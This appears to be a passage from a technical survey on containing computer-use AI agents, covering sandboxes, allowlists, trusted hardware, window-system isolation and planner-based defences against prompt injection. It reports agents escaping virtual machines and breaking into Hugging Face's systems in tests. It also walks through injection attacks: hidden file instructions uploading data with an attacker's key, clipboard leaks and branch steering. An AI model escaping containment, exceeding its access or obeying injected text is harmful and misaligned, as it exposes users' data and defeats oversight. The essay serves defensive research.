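Google offers developers a sandbox that meets this condition for web tasks. It is a container with a web browser inside, which Google's cloud service creates on request. The developer's program tells the browser to open a page, click at a certain position, type or take a screenshot, and a person can watch through a live view. The agent clicks only in the container's browser, not on the developer's own desktop. But the websites it visits are real, so if the developer signs it in to one, it can use that account, and the container doesn't limit what it does there.

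Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a lighter arrangement on the user's own computer, called an *agent workspace*. The agent has its own Windows account and a separate session with its own desktop, so the user can keep working in the original session. Microsoft says this is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine. At the end of 2025, the feature was in preview and off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and doing so enabled it for everyone who used the computer.

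A separate account removes some of the ambient authority that an agent inherits when it runs as the user. It also lets Windows distinguish the agent's actions from the user's in its logs. The agent could still ask for access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the later preview versions, the user could always allow access, be asked each time, or refuse, but the choice applied to all six folders together, so someone who wanted help with one letter in Documents had to grant access to all of them.

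The agent could also use any application installed for all users and any folder open to every account on the computer. These are discretionary permissions, so an agent with access to Documents and a browser could still send a document off the computer. Microsoft warns in its guidance that malicious content in a document or on the screen could lead an agent to leak data.

Microsoft says in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) that the workspace rests on recognised security boundaries, which the company will defend under its usual policy for security fixes. Microsoft therefore intends to treat a way across the boundary as a security flaw. This commitment does not cover an agent that stays inside the workspace and misuses a folder the user has let it access.

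### An approved address and an unapproved account

Most contained agents need some network access. An *egress allowlist* specifies the destinations they may contact, and a *proxy*, a program that handles all their traffic, blocks connections to any others. Cowork's allowlist had to include the address of Anthropic's API because the product cannot function without it.

An outside report to Anthropic showed that this one entry was enough to leak the user's files. A malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the key to upload them through the interface to the attacker's account. The virtual machine worked as Anthropic had designed it, but the proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

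To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy that accepts requests to its API only if they carry the token issued to the agent's virtual machine. A request that uses any other key, including one hidden in a file, is rejected. The proxy also blocks certain request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork requests from those sent by any other customer's software. However, code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. Cloud sessions send all their traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox that code inside cannot reconfigure or bypass.

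Anthropic now regards an allowlist as a grant of capabilities. Approving an address gives the agent every function available there, whether or not the task needs it. For a computer-use agent, this makes allowlists much less restrictive than they look. An agent with access to a webmail site can email anyone, and one with access to a file-sharing site may be able to upload to a stranger's account or make a private folder public.

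Checking the account as well as the address prevents only some of these leaks. Cowork's new proxy stops uploads to another Anthropic customer, but a similar check on webmail would still let the agent send a message from the right account to the wrong person. To prevent that, the operator would have to restrict recipients or certain functions of the site. The browser encrypts these details before sending them, so a proxy that can read only the destination cannot enforce such a rule.

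### What security software can no longer see

Isolation can also block a company's own security monitoring. Many companies run *endpoint detection and response* software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. When Anthropic showed Cowork to corporate security teams, they asked why this software could not monitor activity inside it. The software detected Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and could not inspect its contents.

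Administrators can export event logs from Cowork, but Anthropic acknowledges that doing so afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. Moving the session to the cloud doesn't restore the lost visibility, because the work then runs on computers the customer doesn't control, and the customer has to rely on the records Anthropic provides.

The logs may not reveal a leak. If injected text leads an agent to send data through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

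### When highly capable agents attack the boundary

In its May 2026 account, Anthropic described hypervisors and other established components as dependable and its own additions as the weak points. Later that year, evidence from other sources made ordinary virtual machines look less secure.

The security company Trail of Bits reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped three times from an ordinary virtual machine on a researcher's computer. The test was informal and favoured the model in some ways. The researcher used an older version of Linux and started the agent outside the virtual machine, with access to it, so that a crash would not end the attempt. But updating the software after each escape did not prevent the next one. The security writer Bruce Schneier also wrote, in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), that the approach "won't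 work".

Package services, from which a sandbox downloads software, have also failed to contain agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in internal tests used such a service to reach the internet and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows that an agent can attack a service on its allowlist as well as misuse it. The agents were doing hacking exercises under reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often an office agent would attempt anything similar.

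OpenAI responded with stricter isolation for risky workloads. It designed the new network controls so that taking over one workload or supporting service would not, by itself, give an agent access to the internet.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) thinks the known incidents may be only a small part of the total. Outside investigators were still finding traces of agent activity on public websites. Green also criticises how OpenAI handled the warning signs. One of its teams noticed an agent posting messages to other agents in late May, but the company did not act until early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the package service. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals. A boundary that fails can still give people time to respond, but only if someone is monitoring it.

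There is also a good case for making the boundary smaller and harder to attack. Trail of Bits ran the same model against Firecracker, a virtualisation system with few features, built for security. The model crashed the host but did not escape, though the researcher says it might have escaped with more time. Trail of Bits recommends such systems, along with minimal privileges, active monitoring, time limits and a fresh environment for each job.

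These measures are worthwhile even if the most capable agents can sometimes defeat them. The credential leak and the upload to a stranger's account did not require breaking out of confinement, and tighter rules on files and network traffic would have prevented both. Each feature the operator removes also leaves the agent with less to attack.

That advice is harder to follow for an agent that works through a screen. Trail of Bits lists a display among the features that seem harmless but give an attacker more to exploit. An operator can reduce this risk by having software inside the virtual machine draw the screen and send out only finished images, so that the hypervisor doesn't need to provide a display.

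### Putting the checks in protected hardware

Even a small hypervisor may contain flaws. Some researchers therefore use *trusted execution environments*, in which the processor protects code and data even from the operating system and hypervisor. Their *remote attestation* feature lets another computer verify which code is running there before sending it any secrets. *When Agents Handle Secrets* cites a 2025 industry poll in which 18% of organisations already used this kind of protection in production. Its use for agents that take many steps or work together has been studied less.

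*Constraining Host-Level Abuse in Self-Hosted Computer-Use Agents via TEE-Backed Isolation* proposes isolation based on a trusted execution environment (TEE) for agents that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw, which can use the host's browser, files and system commands. Routine operations proceed as usual, but software in a protected cloud environment decides whether to allow operations that could cause serious harm. A trusted component on the user's machine then checks that decision before carrying out the command.

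The design assesses risk by considering the type of action, its target, the context and the likely effect together. A list of forbidden commands would not be enough, because deleting a file might be routine in a temporary folder but disastrous in a payroll folder. In the paper's evaluation, the system blocked prohibited operations before they ran and preserved normal functions, but it reduced speed by an amount that varied with the deployment.

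Protected hardware can stop an agent from altering the decision, but the decision can still be wrong. Unlike a command to delete a file, a click doesn't specify the action or its target.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes a worse case, in which the agent has already taken full control of its virtual machine and the host computer may be helping it. It puts the agent in one protected virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The agent's machine has one connection for files and one for network traffic, and both lead to the supervisor, which applies the user's rules.

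The agent receives only fake credentials. When it makes a request that the rules allow, the supervisor substitutes the real ones, so the agent never holds real credentials that could be stolen. The supervisor also sends its records to a ledger outside the computer that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The supervisor opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has stored a record of it. If an attacker later takes over the supervisor as well, the earlier entries remain intact.

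Abdollahi and colleagues measured the delay on 12 tasks, running each six times. The average task took 85.7 seconds with the ordinary setup, 91.4 with Airlock and 95.0 with both Airlock and the ledger. Processing on the computer took about a third longer, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model's replies. No commercial processor yet had the Arm security features the design requires, so the team used a development board that imitates them. The claims about security rest on an analysis of the design, not on these experiments.

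Airlock's guarantees would not cover a leak like the one through Anthropic's interface. The supervisor checks a request's destination and type, but Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude the misuse of authorised remote services. They also don't claim to close every covert channel. An agent colluding with the host could still signal by timing its remaining requests to the host or by competing for shared hardware, much as Lampson's service could by varying the load on the machine.

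## Separating windows, clipboard and input on a shared desktop

A virtual machine separates the agent's desktop from the user's, but the programs inside it still share one screen, one clipboard and one stream of keyboard and pointer input. If the agent has a payroll program and a web browser open, the virtual machine doesn't separate them from each other. Their separation depends on the *display server*, the program that draws windows and delivers input to applications. Most display servers are based on systems whose designers trusted every application.

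### The Alto's friendly programs

*Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) traces this trust to the Xerox Alto, a personal computer of the 1970s. The Alto's designers assumed a single user and friendly programs, and wanted those programs to cooperate. Microsoft Windows and the X Window System, long the standard on Unix and Linux, inherited both assumptions.

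In X, an application is a *client* that sends requests to the server and receives events such as key presses. *Securing The X Window System With SELinux* (Kilpatrick, Salamon and Vance, 2003) counts 120 operations on at least 15 types of object in the basic protocol. The server restricted who could connect, but not what a client did afterwards. Any client could copy the contents of another client's window, monitor the keyboard, draw in a window it did not own or send fake key presses. A hostile program could therefore type commands into a user's terminal, or make a payroll program appear to show the wrong salary.

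Screenshot tools, clipboard managers and agents that work through the screen all rely on this openness. A defender has to let one program see and operate other programs' windows while preventing the rest from doing the same.

When an X program requests the clipboard's contents, the server cannot tell whether the user chose to paste or the program made the request on its own. A background program could therefore collect a password that the user had copied for use elsewhere. Shapiro and colleagues attribute this weakness to a deliberate decision by X's designers to provide mechanisms and leave policy to others.

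### Windows with security labels

In the late 1980s, the US research organisation MITRE drew up requirements for a *compartmented mode workstation*, a desktop for intelligence analysts who handled several kinds of secret at once. *Compartmented mode workstation* (Berger, Picciotto and colleagues, 1990) describes a prototype that met these requirements and still ran off-the-shelf software. Each object had a *sensitivity level*, which determined who could have access, and an *information label*, which recorded the markings the data needed and did not affect access. An unclassified paragraph written in a Top Secret session therefore did not have to become Top Secret.

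According to Kilpatrick and colleagues, each main window also had to show the analyst its security domain and whether it was receiving input, using marks that applications could not forge. The workstation needed a *trusted path*, a link between the user and the system that no application can imitate or intercept, which is most important when the user types a password.

Trusted X, a prototype funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, was designed to meet class B3 of the Orange Book. Checking an entire X server to that standard would have taken a huge amount of work, so Epstein, McHugh and colleagues (1993) ran a separate copy of an ordinary X server for each sensitivity level in use and surrounded the copies with a relatively small amount of trusted code. A Secret program could still abuse its X server, but only other Secret programs shared that server.

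Some of these ideas reached a commercial product, the Trusted Extensions for the Solaris operating system. According to Oracle's *Trusted X Window System Environment*, the system keeps separate data-transfer sessions for different labels and users. According to OpenIndiana documentation (2009), a client can write only to windows with its own label, but it can read window *properties* at its own level or below. Properties are small pieces of data attached to a window that X programs use for cut and paste. A High program can therefore take in text from a Low one, but not the reverse, in line with the label rules for secrecy.

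Labels do not stop programs with the same label from attacking each other. A malicious script that draws a fake password box, for example, breaks no rule about levels. Shapiro and colleagues criticise the workstation projects for giving this problem almost no attention. The omission matters for office agents, because a company that labels everything "internal" would leave all its applications in one compartment.

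Demand for these desktops was weak, as it was for other multilevel systems. *NetTop 8 Years Later* reports that by the end of the 1990s, commercial technology without adequate security dominated the US government's most sensitive systems. The National Security Agency's advisory board concluded that government customers had too little buying power to make vendors improve its security.

### Adding SELinux to X

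Kilpatrick and colleagues worked to extend SELinux's rules to X, with sponsorship from the National Security Agency. They considered giving each security domain its own X server, as Trusted X had done for each security level, but SELinux systems have so many domains that a user would have needed too many servers. They therefore designed a single server that labels windows and other shared objects and checks requests against the SELinux policy before carrying them out. If the policy forbids two programs from exchanging messages through the operating system, it can also forbid one from copying the other's window.

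Preventing unauthorized screenshots takes more than one check. The server can refuse a program's request to read another window's image. But the program could also open an empty window with no background over the other one, and the new window might then contain the pixels underneath. The design checks for permission in that case too, and fills the new window with a plain background if the program has no right to copy those pixels.

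The clipboard was harder to control because X programs use properties for cut and paste, drag and drop, and instructions to the window manager. The program requesting the data chooses the name of the property that will carry it, so a policy cannot recognise clipboard transfers by name. Kilpatrick and colleagues suggested that a trusted window manager should take each new selection and hold it in a specially labelled window. This depended on X extensions that other developers were still working on.

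The design by Kilpatrick and colleagues does not address covert channels, and it needs a trusted window manager to label the input stream according to which window is active. It also has to work with programs that weren't written to handle refusals. If a user tries to paste a secret into a less secret window, the paste should fail as though the clipboard were empty. Other refusals might make a program freeze, which the researchers thought preferable to weaker security.

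X gained a framework for such controls, called XACE, and an SELinux module for it, but existing applications remained a problem. Toth (2007), in *trusted X and cut&paste*, reported that even an ordinary terminal program used the clipboard protocol in ways that earlier trusted designs could not support, and that patching every application was not realistic. A commenter on LWN's *XDC2012* (2012) argued that X could never be secure, partly because many programs ignore error codes and would crash if the server refused their requests.

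### The EROS Window System

Shapiro and colleagues built a window system from scratch for EROS, a research operating system based on *capabilities*, which are unforgeable tokens that give their holder the right to use a particular object. A program cannot use a session without the capability for it. The design isolates applications completely by default and follows nine rules, with three exceptions.

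| Rule | What it requires | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | One session cannot observe or affect another | Closing a session also closes those nested inside it |
| No mutable sharing | The server offers clients no shared state that they can change | None |
| Few resource types | The server manages as few kinds of object as possible | None |
| Simple algorithms | Complex graphics work stays out of the server | None |
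| Restricted communication | Clients can communicate only as far as familiar habits such as cut and paste require | None |
| Volitional traceability | Nothing passes between applications through the server without an authorising user action | None |
| Bounded resources | The server does not queue incoming input or requests, and clients supply any extra memory | Records of open windows use the server's own memory |
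| Small size | Evaluators can examine the whole server | None |
| Low variance | Each event goes to one recipient, and each operation takes a small, fixed time | A paste involves messages to both applications |

The exception for window records leaves clients a way to pass information, much like the disk quota in Millen's story. One client could use up the available windows, and another could detect that none were left. Shapiro and colleagues planned a quota to limit this but had not implemented it.

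Each window belongs to a *session*, and the display server delivers input only to the session that owns the window. Sessions can be nested, so a desktop shell can display an application within its own window without seeing what the user types into the application. An application can also check that its session comes from the display server and not from a program trying to spy on it.

X draws windows on the server, which has to notify a program when part of its window comes into view and needs redrawing. A second program can trigger these notices by moving its own window, and so signal the first. In EROS, each program draws its picture in memory it shares with the server, and the server only copies the picture to the screen. When a window comes into view, the server already has the picture and doesn't have to notify the program. This design also removes most of the drawing code from the part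 of the system that users must trust.

#### Connecting a paste to a person

X announces a cut to every program that has registered an interest in the clipboard, while the EROS server sends nothing to the destination until the user pastes. The EROS server has a table of the keystrokes that authorise a cut or paste, such as Control-V.

Menus are more difficult, because the server cannot determine what a click at a given position does in the application. EROS therefore requires the application to mark its cut and paste areas with special invisible windows. When the pointer is over one, the server shows a distinctive cursor. A click there authorises the transfer only if that cursor has been visible for a minimum time, so a program cannot gain authorisation by placing a paste area under the pointer just as the user clicks.

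Pasting from a Low program into a High one can also leak information, because the two usually negotiate a format. The sender lists the formats it can supply and the recipient replies with its choice, which sends a message from High to Low. EROS avoids this by having the sender supply the data in its own format, along with a small conversion program that the recipient runs and that cannot communicate with the outside. One leak remained in the implementation, because the sender could detect when the recipient released the memory. Shapiro and colleagues intended to close it by transferring ownership of the memory at the moment of the paste.

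#### Showing the user who is asking

An application can imitate inside its own window any label that the server draws on a window's border. EROS gives the active window a bright border, dims the others and reserves a strip at the bottom of the screen for labels. When a trusted program asks for a password, EROS tints every other window red.

Most dialogs don't need this protection. An application can draw a perfect imitation of the "Save As" box, but this doesn't give it access to the user's files, because only the real box holds the capability for them.

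#### What the prototype established

The server has fewer than 4,500 lines of code, about a tenth the size of earlier trusted window systems such as Trusted X, so a thorough examination is feasible. There is little evidence about daily use. Few common applications ran on EROS, and the informal usability test consisted of a four-year-old making a picture in a paint program. Shapiro and colleagues suspected that covert channels could carry less information than in X, but did not try to prove it.

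The design also allows for mandatory control, but the prototype did not implement it. Each session can have a label, and the server calls a function to check whether two windows may communicate. In the prototype, that function always allowed communication, so a transfer required only the user's action.

DOpE, a window system that Norman Feske and Hermann Härtig built in Dresden for real-time use, has a similar design because predictable timing also calls for a simple server. Its core and drivers came to 7,000 lines, and Shapiro and colleagues attribute most of the difference in size from EROS to the buttons and other controls that DOpE draws itself. In 2005 Feske and Christian Helmuth presented Nitpicker, which reduced the server to about 1,500 lines. It leaves drawing to the applications, as EROS does, but also places a label on each window and runs existing X programs alongside protected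 ones, so users can keep their software.

### Current controls on capture, input and the clipboard

Many Linux desktops have now replaced X with Wayland, in which the display server is called a *compositor*. Under Wayland, a program needs special privileges to record the screen or control other applications. According to LWN, the graphics developer Martin Peres recommended combining two ways of granting them, assigning privileges to particular programs in advance and judging the user's intent from their actions. He also wanted users to be able to see which programs held these privileges and revoke them.

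Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* documents an interface of the second kind. A program asks to control the pointer, keyboard or touchscreen, and can also request the contents of the screen and clipboard. The desktop typically shows a dialog in which the user chooses what to share. By default the permission lasts for one session, but a program can ask to keep it until someone revokes it. One approval covers every click a computer-use agent makes while the permission lasts.

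Compositors can also treat sandboxed programs differently from others. Wayland's *Security context* protocol lets a sandbox identify the connections that come from inside it, so that the compositor can limit what they do. The protocol is still in its testing phase, and 7 of the 16 compositors listed support it, including KDE's but not GNOME's. Noctalia's *Sandboxed Wayland clients* describes a compositor that denies sandboxed programs screen capture and virtual input but allows them ordinary use of the clipboard. A computer-use agent needs screen capture and virtual input, so the protocol is better suited to restricting the applications around the agent than the agent itself.

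*Document security considerations of protocols*, from the Wayland project's repository, classes the protocols for sending text to other programs, listing their windows and locking the screen as privileged, along with the more obvious ones for taking screenshots.

Wayland's clipboard still relies on a rough guess about what the user wants. In a 2021 mailing-list exchange, Alyssa Ross pointed out that a compositor cannot know whether someone typing in a window also means to paste there, so a malicious program could read the clipboard when the user types for some other reason. Ser (2021), in *Proxying Wayland for security*, replied that the program would first need the user to make its window active. Ser conceded that a large transparent window could trick the user into doing this, though the user should notice that clicks no longer reach the window underneath.

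Spectrum's *Proxying Wayland for untrusted clients* proposes an intermediary between applications and the compositor. It could prompt the user for permission before a program captures the screen or reads the clipboard. Wayland itself does not support such prompts for the clipboard. The intermediary could also draw coloured window borders that applications cannot forge, as does Qubes OS, a desktop system that keeps groups of applications in separate virtual machines.

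*Wayland Security Modules* (Sloane, 2025) also returns to labels, with a prototype that lets SELinux govern a Wayland desktop. One of its intended uses is a workstation connected to two sensitive networks and the internet. If someone copies text from a program on one sensitive network, the compositor blocks pasting it into a program on the other. Only a trusted application can handle both, and it must label each item it places on the clipboard.

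For screenshots, the prototype checks each window separately. Ideally, the compositor would blank out only the windows that the program may not see. The agent in the payroll example could then receive a picture of the web page with the salaries removed. Sloane found the clipboard checks straightforward, but partial screenshots fitted poorly with the way compositors work.

Pekka Paalanen, another Wayland developer, objected that most Wayland requests have no way to fail gracefully. The compositor can only disconnect the program, and programs send many requests in a row, assuming the earlier ones succeeded. Paalanen preferred that compositors consult a security policy at points where the protocol already allows refusal. Sloane replied that blocking pastes and screenshots had caused no trouble at the protocol level, and that whoever wrote an overly strict policy would be responsible for what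 it broke. They disagree mostly about how much else a policy can safely block, since both accept that some requests have to go through.

The separate Windows desktop for agents, described earlier, avoids many of these questions by moving the agent away from the user's windows. Codex on a Mac instead reads the user's own applications through their accessibility trees.

### When the agent makes the click

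EROS and Wayland both check for a user's action before they let clipboard data through. This is reasonable when a person supplies the input, but when a computer-use agent does, a keystroke no longer shows that a person agreed to the transfer. Shapiro and colleagues did not consider such an agent, so this is an inference from their design, but it follows directly from how the server works.

Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to copy a salary from the payroll window into a form. The agent selects the figure, presses Control-C, clicks in the form and presses Control-V. The EROS server, working as designed, finds both keystrokes in its table and allows the transfer. The minimum time for the special cursor doesn't help, since the agent can wait. On Wayland, the agent makes the attacker's window active with one click, and there may be nobody at the screen to notice.

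The same applies to the real "Save As" box. Its security depends on the assumption that whoever chooses a file in it is entitled to do so. Likewise, Shapiro and colleagues judged that drag and drop was not a significant covert channel because people can move a mouse only so fast. Software can send pointer movements much faster, so a designer would need to limit their rate.

These designs still protect against other programs. A malicious application in the background of an EROS desktop cannot read the payroll window or take the clipboard, whether a person or an agent is operating the desktop. But the designs no longer stop a transfer that a manipulated agent carries out itself.

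Mandatory labels do not have this weakness, because they do not depend on who pressed the key. If the payroll session is labeled High and the browser session Low, a working label check refuses the paste. EROS was meant to require both a user action and the policy's permission, but the prototype lacked the policy check. That check matters more when an agent controls the keyboard, because requiring a user action then provides little protection.

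Even perfect clipboard controls can't stop an agent from reading a salary in one window and retyping it in another. The information passes through the agent's model, so the display server registers only a window capture and, some time later, key presses. A defender therefore has to control which windows the agent can see and which it can type in, as well as what passes between them. Sloane's separate check on each captured window controls what the agent can see.

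A display server could distinguish the agent's input from a person's. In EROS, each input device has a small helper program that reports events through its own capability, and Shapiro and colleagues expected new devices to be easy to add. An operator could connect the agent as another device whose clicks would work buttons and menus but not authorise a transfer between sessions. The SELinux design for X already labels input, but with a single label for the whole stream. Neither project proposed using these features to restrict an agent. The idea would fail wherever the agent's input enters below the display server, for example through a virtual machine's emulated keyboard, because its key presses would be indistinguishable from a person's.

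### Keeping approval out of the agent's reach

The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own session. Wayland's official manual describes a *system compositor* that hosts several complete desktops, such as a secure one and a personal one, and switches between them. EROS gives each user account an independent copy of the entire window system and connects it to the screen and keyboard at login. If the agent has its own account and no remote access to the user's desktop, any click on that desktop again comes from the user.

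Inside its own session, the agent can still approve anything that a click can approve, so the operator has to choose what the session contains. A session with the payroll but no web browser limits what the agent can do with a salary, even if the agent accepts every dialog.

A trusted path can protect decisions that have to be made on the shared screen. Kilpatrick and colleagues mention a key sequence that always returns the system to its login screen, whatever applications are running. EROS has its red tint and its trusted sessions. Both were intended to stop a program from deceiving a person. With an agent, the system must also keep the agent's input from reaching the trusted window, or the agent could operate the genuine dialog itself. The same requirement applies to the Linux dialog for sharing the screen and keyboard, because a program that already controls the pointer could use it to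 grant itself more access unless the compositor accepts only physical input there.

Approval can also take place outside the agent's desktop. In the two hardware-protected designs described earlier, a component in a separate protected environment checks what the agent wants to do, and the agent has no pointer that can operate it. A confirmation on the user's phone would work on the same principle, as long as the agent cannot control the phone or read its messages. People who receive too many requests will approve them out of habit, so requests are best kept for transfers that cross a boundary in the policy.

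The person also needs to see the exact text being transferred and its destination. If the phone shows only the agent's summary, such as "update the tax form", a manipulated agent can describe a leak as routine work. The display server or the supervising program should supply these details, since neither takes instructions from the web page.

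## Keeping screen content from choosing the agent's actions

A confirmation on the user's phone protects only the decisions the user is asked to confirm. The agent makes all the others by itself, while looking at a screen that may contain an attacker's text. It has to look at the screen to find the buttons it clicks.

Checking each action in advance is also harder for computer-use agents than for other agents. Many agents use *typed tools*, which are named functions with labelled inputs. To send an email, such an agent calls a function with a recipient, a subject and a body, and a policy can check the recipient. A computer-use agent supplies only a pixel position, so a policy has no comparable input to check.

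Since training cannot rule out prompt injection, several systems published in 2026 instead control which parts of the agent an attacker's words can reach.

### A planner that cannot see the screen

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two language models. The *planner* receives the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads anything an outsider could have written. The *quarantined model* reads the untrusted material and answers questions about it, but cannot use tools. The split follows Biba's integrity rules.

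CaMeL, a 2025 system for agents with typed tools, has the planner write a complete program before anything reads the data. If a user wants an article summarised and sent to Alice, the program fetches the article, has the quarantined model summarise it and sends the summary to Alice. An instruction in the article to email somebody else has no effect, because the program has no such step.

The planner has no information about the current state of the desktop, such as whether a browser is open, where the search box is, or whether a cookie notice covers the page. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues showed in January 2026 that it can still write the whole program in advance if it includes a branch for each likely situation. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, organises every stage of the program as *observe, verify, act*.

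One of their test tasks is "Browse the natural products database", which starts with a browser open at drugs.com. The planner receives only the request. To observe, its program has the quarantined model describe whether the screen shows a website, an empty search page or the desktop. To verify, another isolated model compares that description with each possibility the planner listed and returns "OK", "fail" or "unknown". An ordinary interpreter then chooses a branch of the program based on the result.

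If a website is open, the program then looks for the site's search box, clicks it and types the query. If the desktop is showing, it opens a browser first. After a site search, it checks whether the page looks relevant, and if not, it searches the web from the address bar. It also has steps for closing a cookie notice, with four descriptions of the button in case one fails.

Even this small task is awkward to plan without seeing the screen. On drugs.com, the link to natural products is in a list of drug categories on another page, and the site's search results don't show it by name. A person would try a few links and go back, but the planner has to write down those attempts before it knows whether it will need them.

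The programs are therefore long, averaging about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks with typed tools. About half the steps are fallbacks that never run. Roughly 24 of the 40 branches depend on the quarantined model's output, so screen content can still influence which path the program takes at many points.

### How much performance survives

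On OSWorld, Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves a small open model by up to 19%. Both figures use *pass@k*, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. They are upper limits on the benefit to a user, who would need a way to identify the successful attempt. On a real desktop, failed attempts might also leave changes behind.

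| Model reading the screen | Tasks counted | Solved undefended, one attempt | Solved with CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | Solved with CaMeL-NOVA, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 109 | 31 | 62 (five attempts) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 339 | 60 | 51 | 77 (three attempts) |

The 109 tasks in the Claude row are the ones the undefended agent had solved within 15 steps. The 57% figure represents 62 of those 109 tasks, and it falls to 28% with a single attempt.

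The 19% gain for UI-TARS is a relative increase in its benchmark score, from 24.4% to 29.0%. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as solved by default because it cannot grade them automatically. The defended agent also had three attempts, while the undefended agent had one. When each had one attempt, the defended agent solved fewer tasks than the undefended one.

Better planners would probably help. Three quite different screen-reading models scored within 3.3 percentage points of each other on the same 60 tasks, but results varied widely between planners. On a set of 17 tasks, the best planner, GPT-5, solved 12 within five attempts and the weakest solved 4. Planning in advance also adds fairly little computation. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a variant that consulted the planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many.

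The split also helps keep screen content private, because a remote planner can work from the request alone while an open model on the operator's own computer reads the screen.

### What a fixed plan guarantees

CaMeL-NOVA provides *control-flow integrity*, meaning that the planner alone determines which calls the program can make, in what order and under what conditions. It does not guarantee *data-flow security*, which would prevent untrusted content from manipulating the values that go into those calls or determining which branch the program takes.

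In the payroll example, a hidden instruction on the web page to email the salaries would fail, because the program has no email step. But if the page gives a false tax rate, the program enters it, because the planner included a step to copy that figure.

An attacker can also use false content to control which branch the program follows. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. The attacker makes the screen look like a situation the planner prepared for, and the program follows the branch for that situation even though it doesn't apply. The attack adds no new instructions to the program, and the planner may have had a good reason to include the branch.

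The possible harm depends on what the plan contains. A single false answer can send the agent to the wrong website or make the task fail. Diverting a payment requires a plan that already includes a payment, an agent that is logged in, and at least two false answers that fit together. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads and sends information. Foerster and colleagues consider such plans uncommon outside narrow uses, but much office work, such as using customers' records to answer their questions, involves both.

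The original CaMeL can limit data-flow attacks by recording where each value came from and who may receive it, then checking that record before a tool runs. Foerster and colleagues left out this check because a click's effect isn't clear from the click itself. They tried two others on the quarantined model's answer. One compared it with the web page's underlying structure, and the other had an independent model review it against the screenshot.

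Neither the page check nor the independent model was reliable. The page check caught 6 of 10 attempts across two versions of one branch-steering attack, and it raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. The independent model caught 5 of the 10 attempts and raised false alarms on 3 of the 17 tasks. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any data-flow defence for computer-use agents "will necessarily be probabilistic".

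Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, found another gap in CaMeL-NOVA's approach. In their test, the program called the quarantined model to locate one control on a web page, but misleading content led the model to return the position of a different one. The program clicked the wrong control in four of five runs, without leaving its planned branch. A click at the wrong position can have an effect outside the plan, so Foerster and colleagues' description of actions outside the plan as structurally impossible is true only of the calls in the program.

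### Hiding the untrusted parts of the screen

A planner can view the trusted parts of the screen if software can separate them from the rest. On a shopping site, the menus and search controls come from the site's owner, while reviews and advertisements come from other people.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that covers the untrusted regions of a web page with labelled placeholders, such as "user comment". The main agent sees the rest of the page and can choose its next step as it goes. When it needs something from a hidden region, it asks a quarantined model, which may reply only with a true-or-false value, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. A reply of "true", for example, cannot contain an instruction to visit another website.

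On ten purpose-built websites, masking preserved the agents' success rates and cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much. It also stopped every attack in a strengthened version of WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents. But some tasks need text from a hidden region, such as the description of a requested feature, and the user has to approve that text before the agent may read it.

The guarantee holds only if the site's owner is honest and the labels are right. Nikolić and colleagues labelled real sites by hand and needed only 15 to 30 rules for each. They also had a model write the rules from a copy of the page with its text removed, so that nothing written on the page could persuade the model to trust it. The model missed 5.8% of the untrusted groups of elements on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab, but none on Reddit.

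A reply can have the right type and still be wrong. An attacker might get the quarantined model to report that an ordinary request is critical, or that the attacker's code repository is the one the user wants. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* argues that a single bit can steer the planner, which is the same problem Schroeder de Witt raised about limits on leakage.

SA-CUA, the system described in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, starts with the whole screen hidden and reveals only what its rules identify as trusted, so a missing rule makes the agent less useful instead of exposing it to an attacker. The rules use the accessibility tree, so the method also works in desktop applications. When the same model wrote the rules for both systems, SA-CUA left no untrusted free text visible, while Nikolić and colleagues' method missed 44.1% of it. Nikolić and colleagues had found much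 better results with a different model, which suggests that automatic labelling needs testing on each setup.

SA-CUA can also accept an untrusted value without asking the user. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A component that has not seen the post lists the acceptable answers, using trusted sources or the planner's own knowledge. Ordinary code then checks whether "termcolor" is on the list, so nothing written in the post can get an unlisted name accepted. On a test that mixed websites and desktop applications, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for CaMeL-NOVA's design, and no attacks on SA-CUA succeeded.

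Google Chrome's agent also uses masking, in a simpler form. Nikolić and colleagues write that it does not see embedded frames from sites unrelated to the task. A separate model, isolated from web content, vets each action.

### Committing to an action before reading

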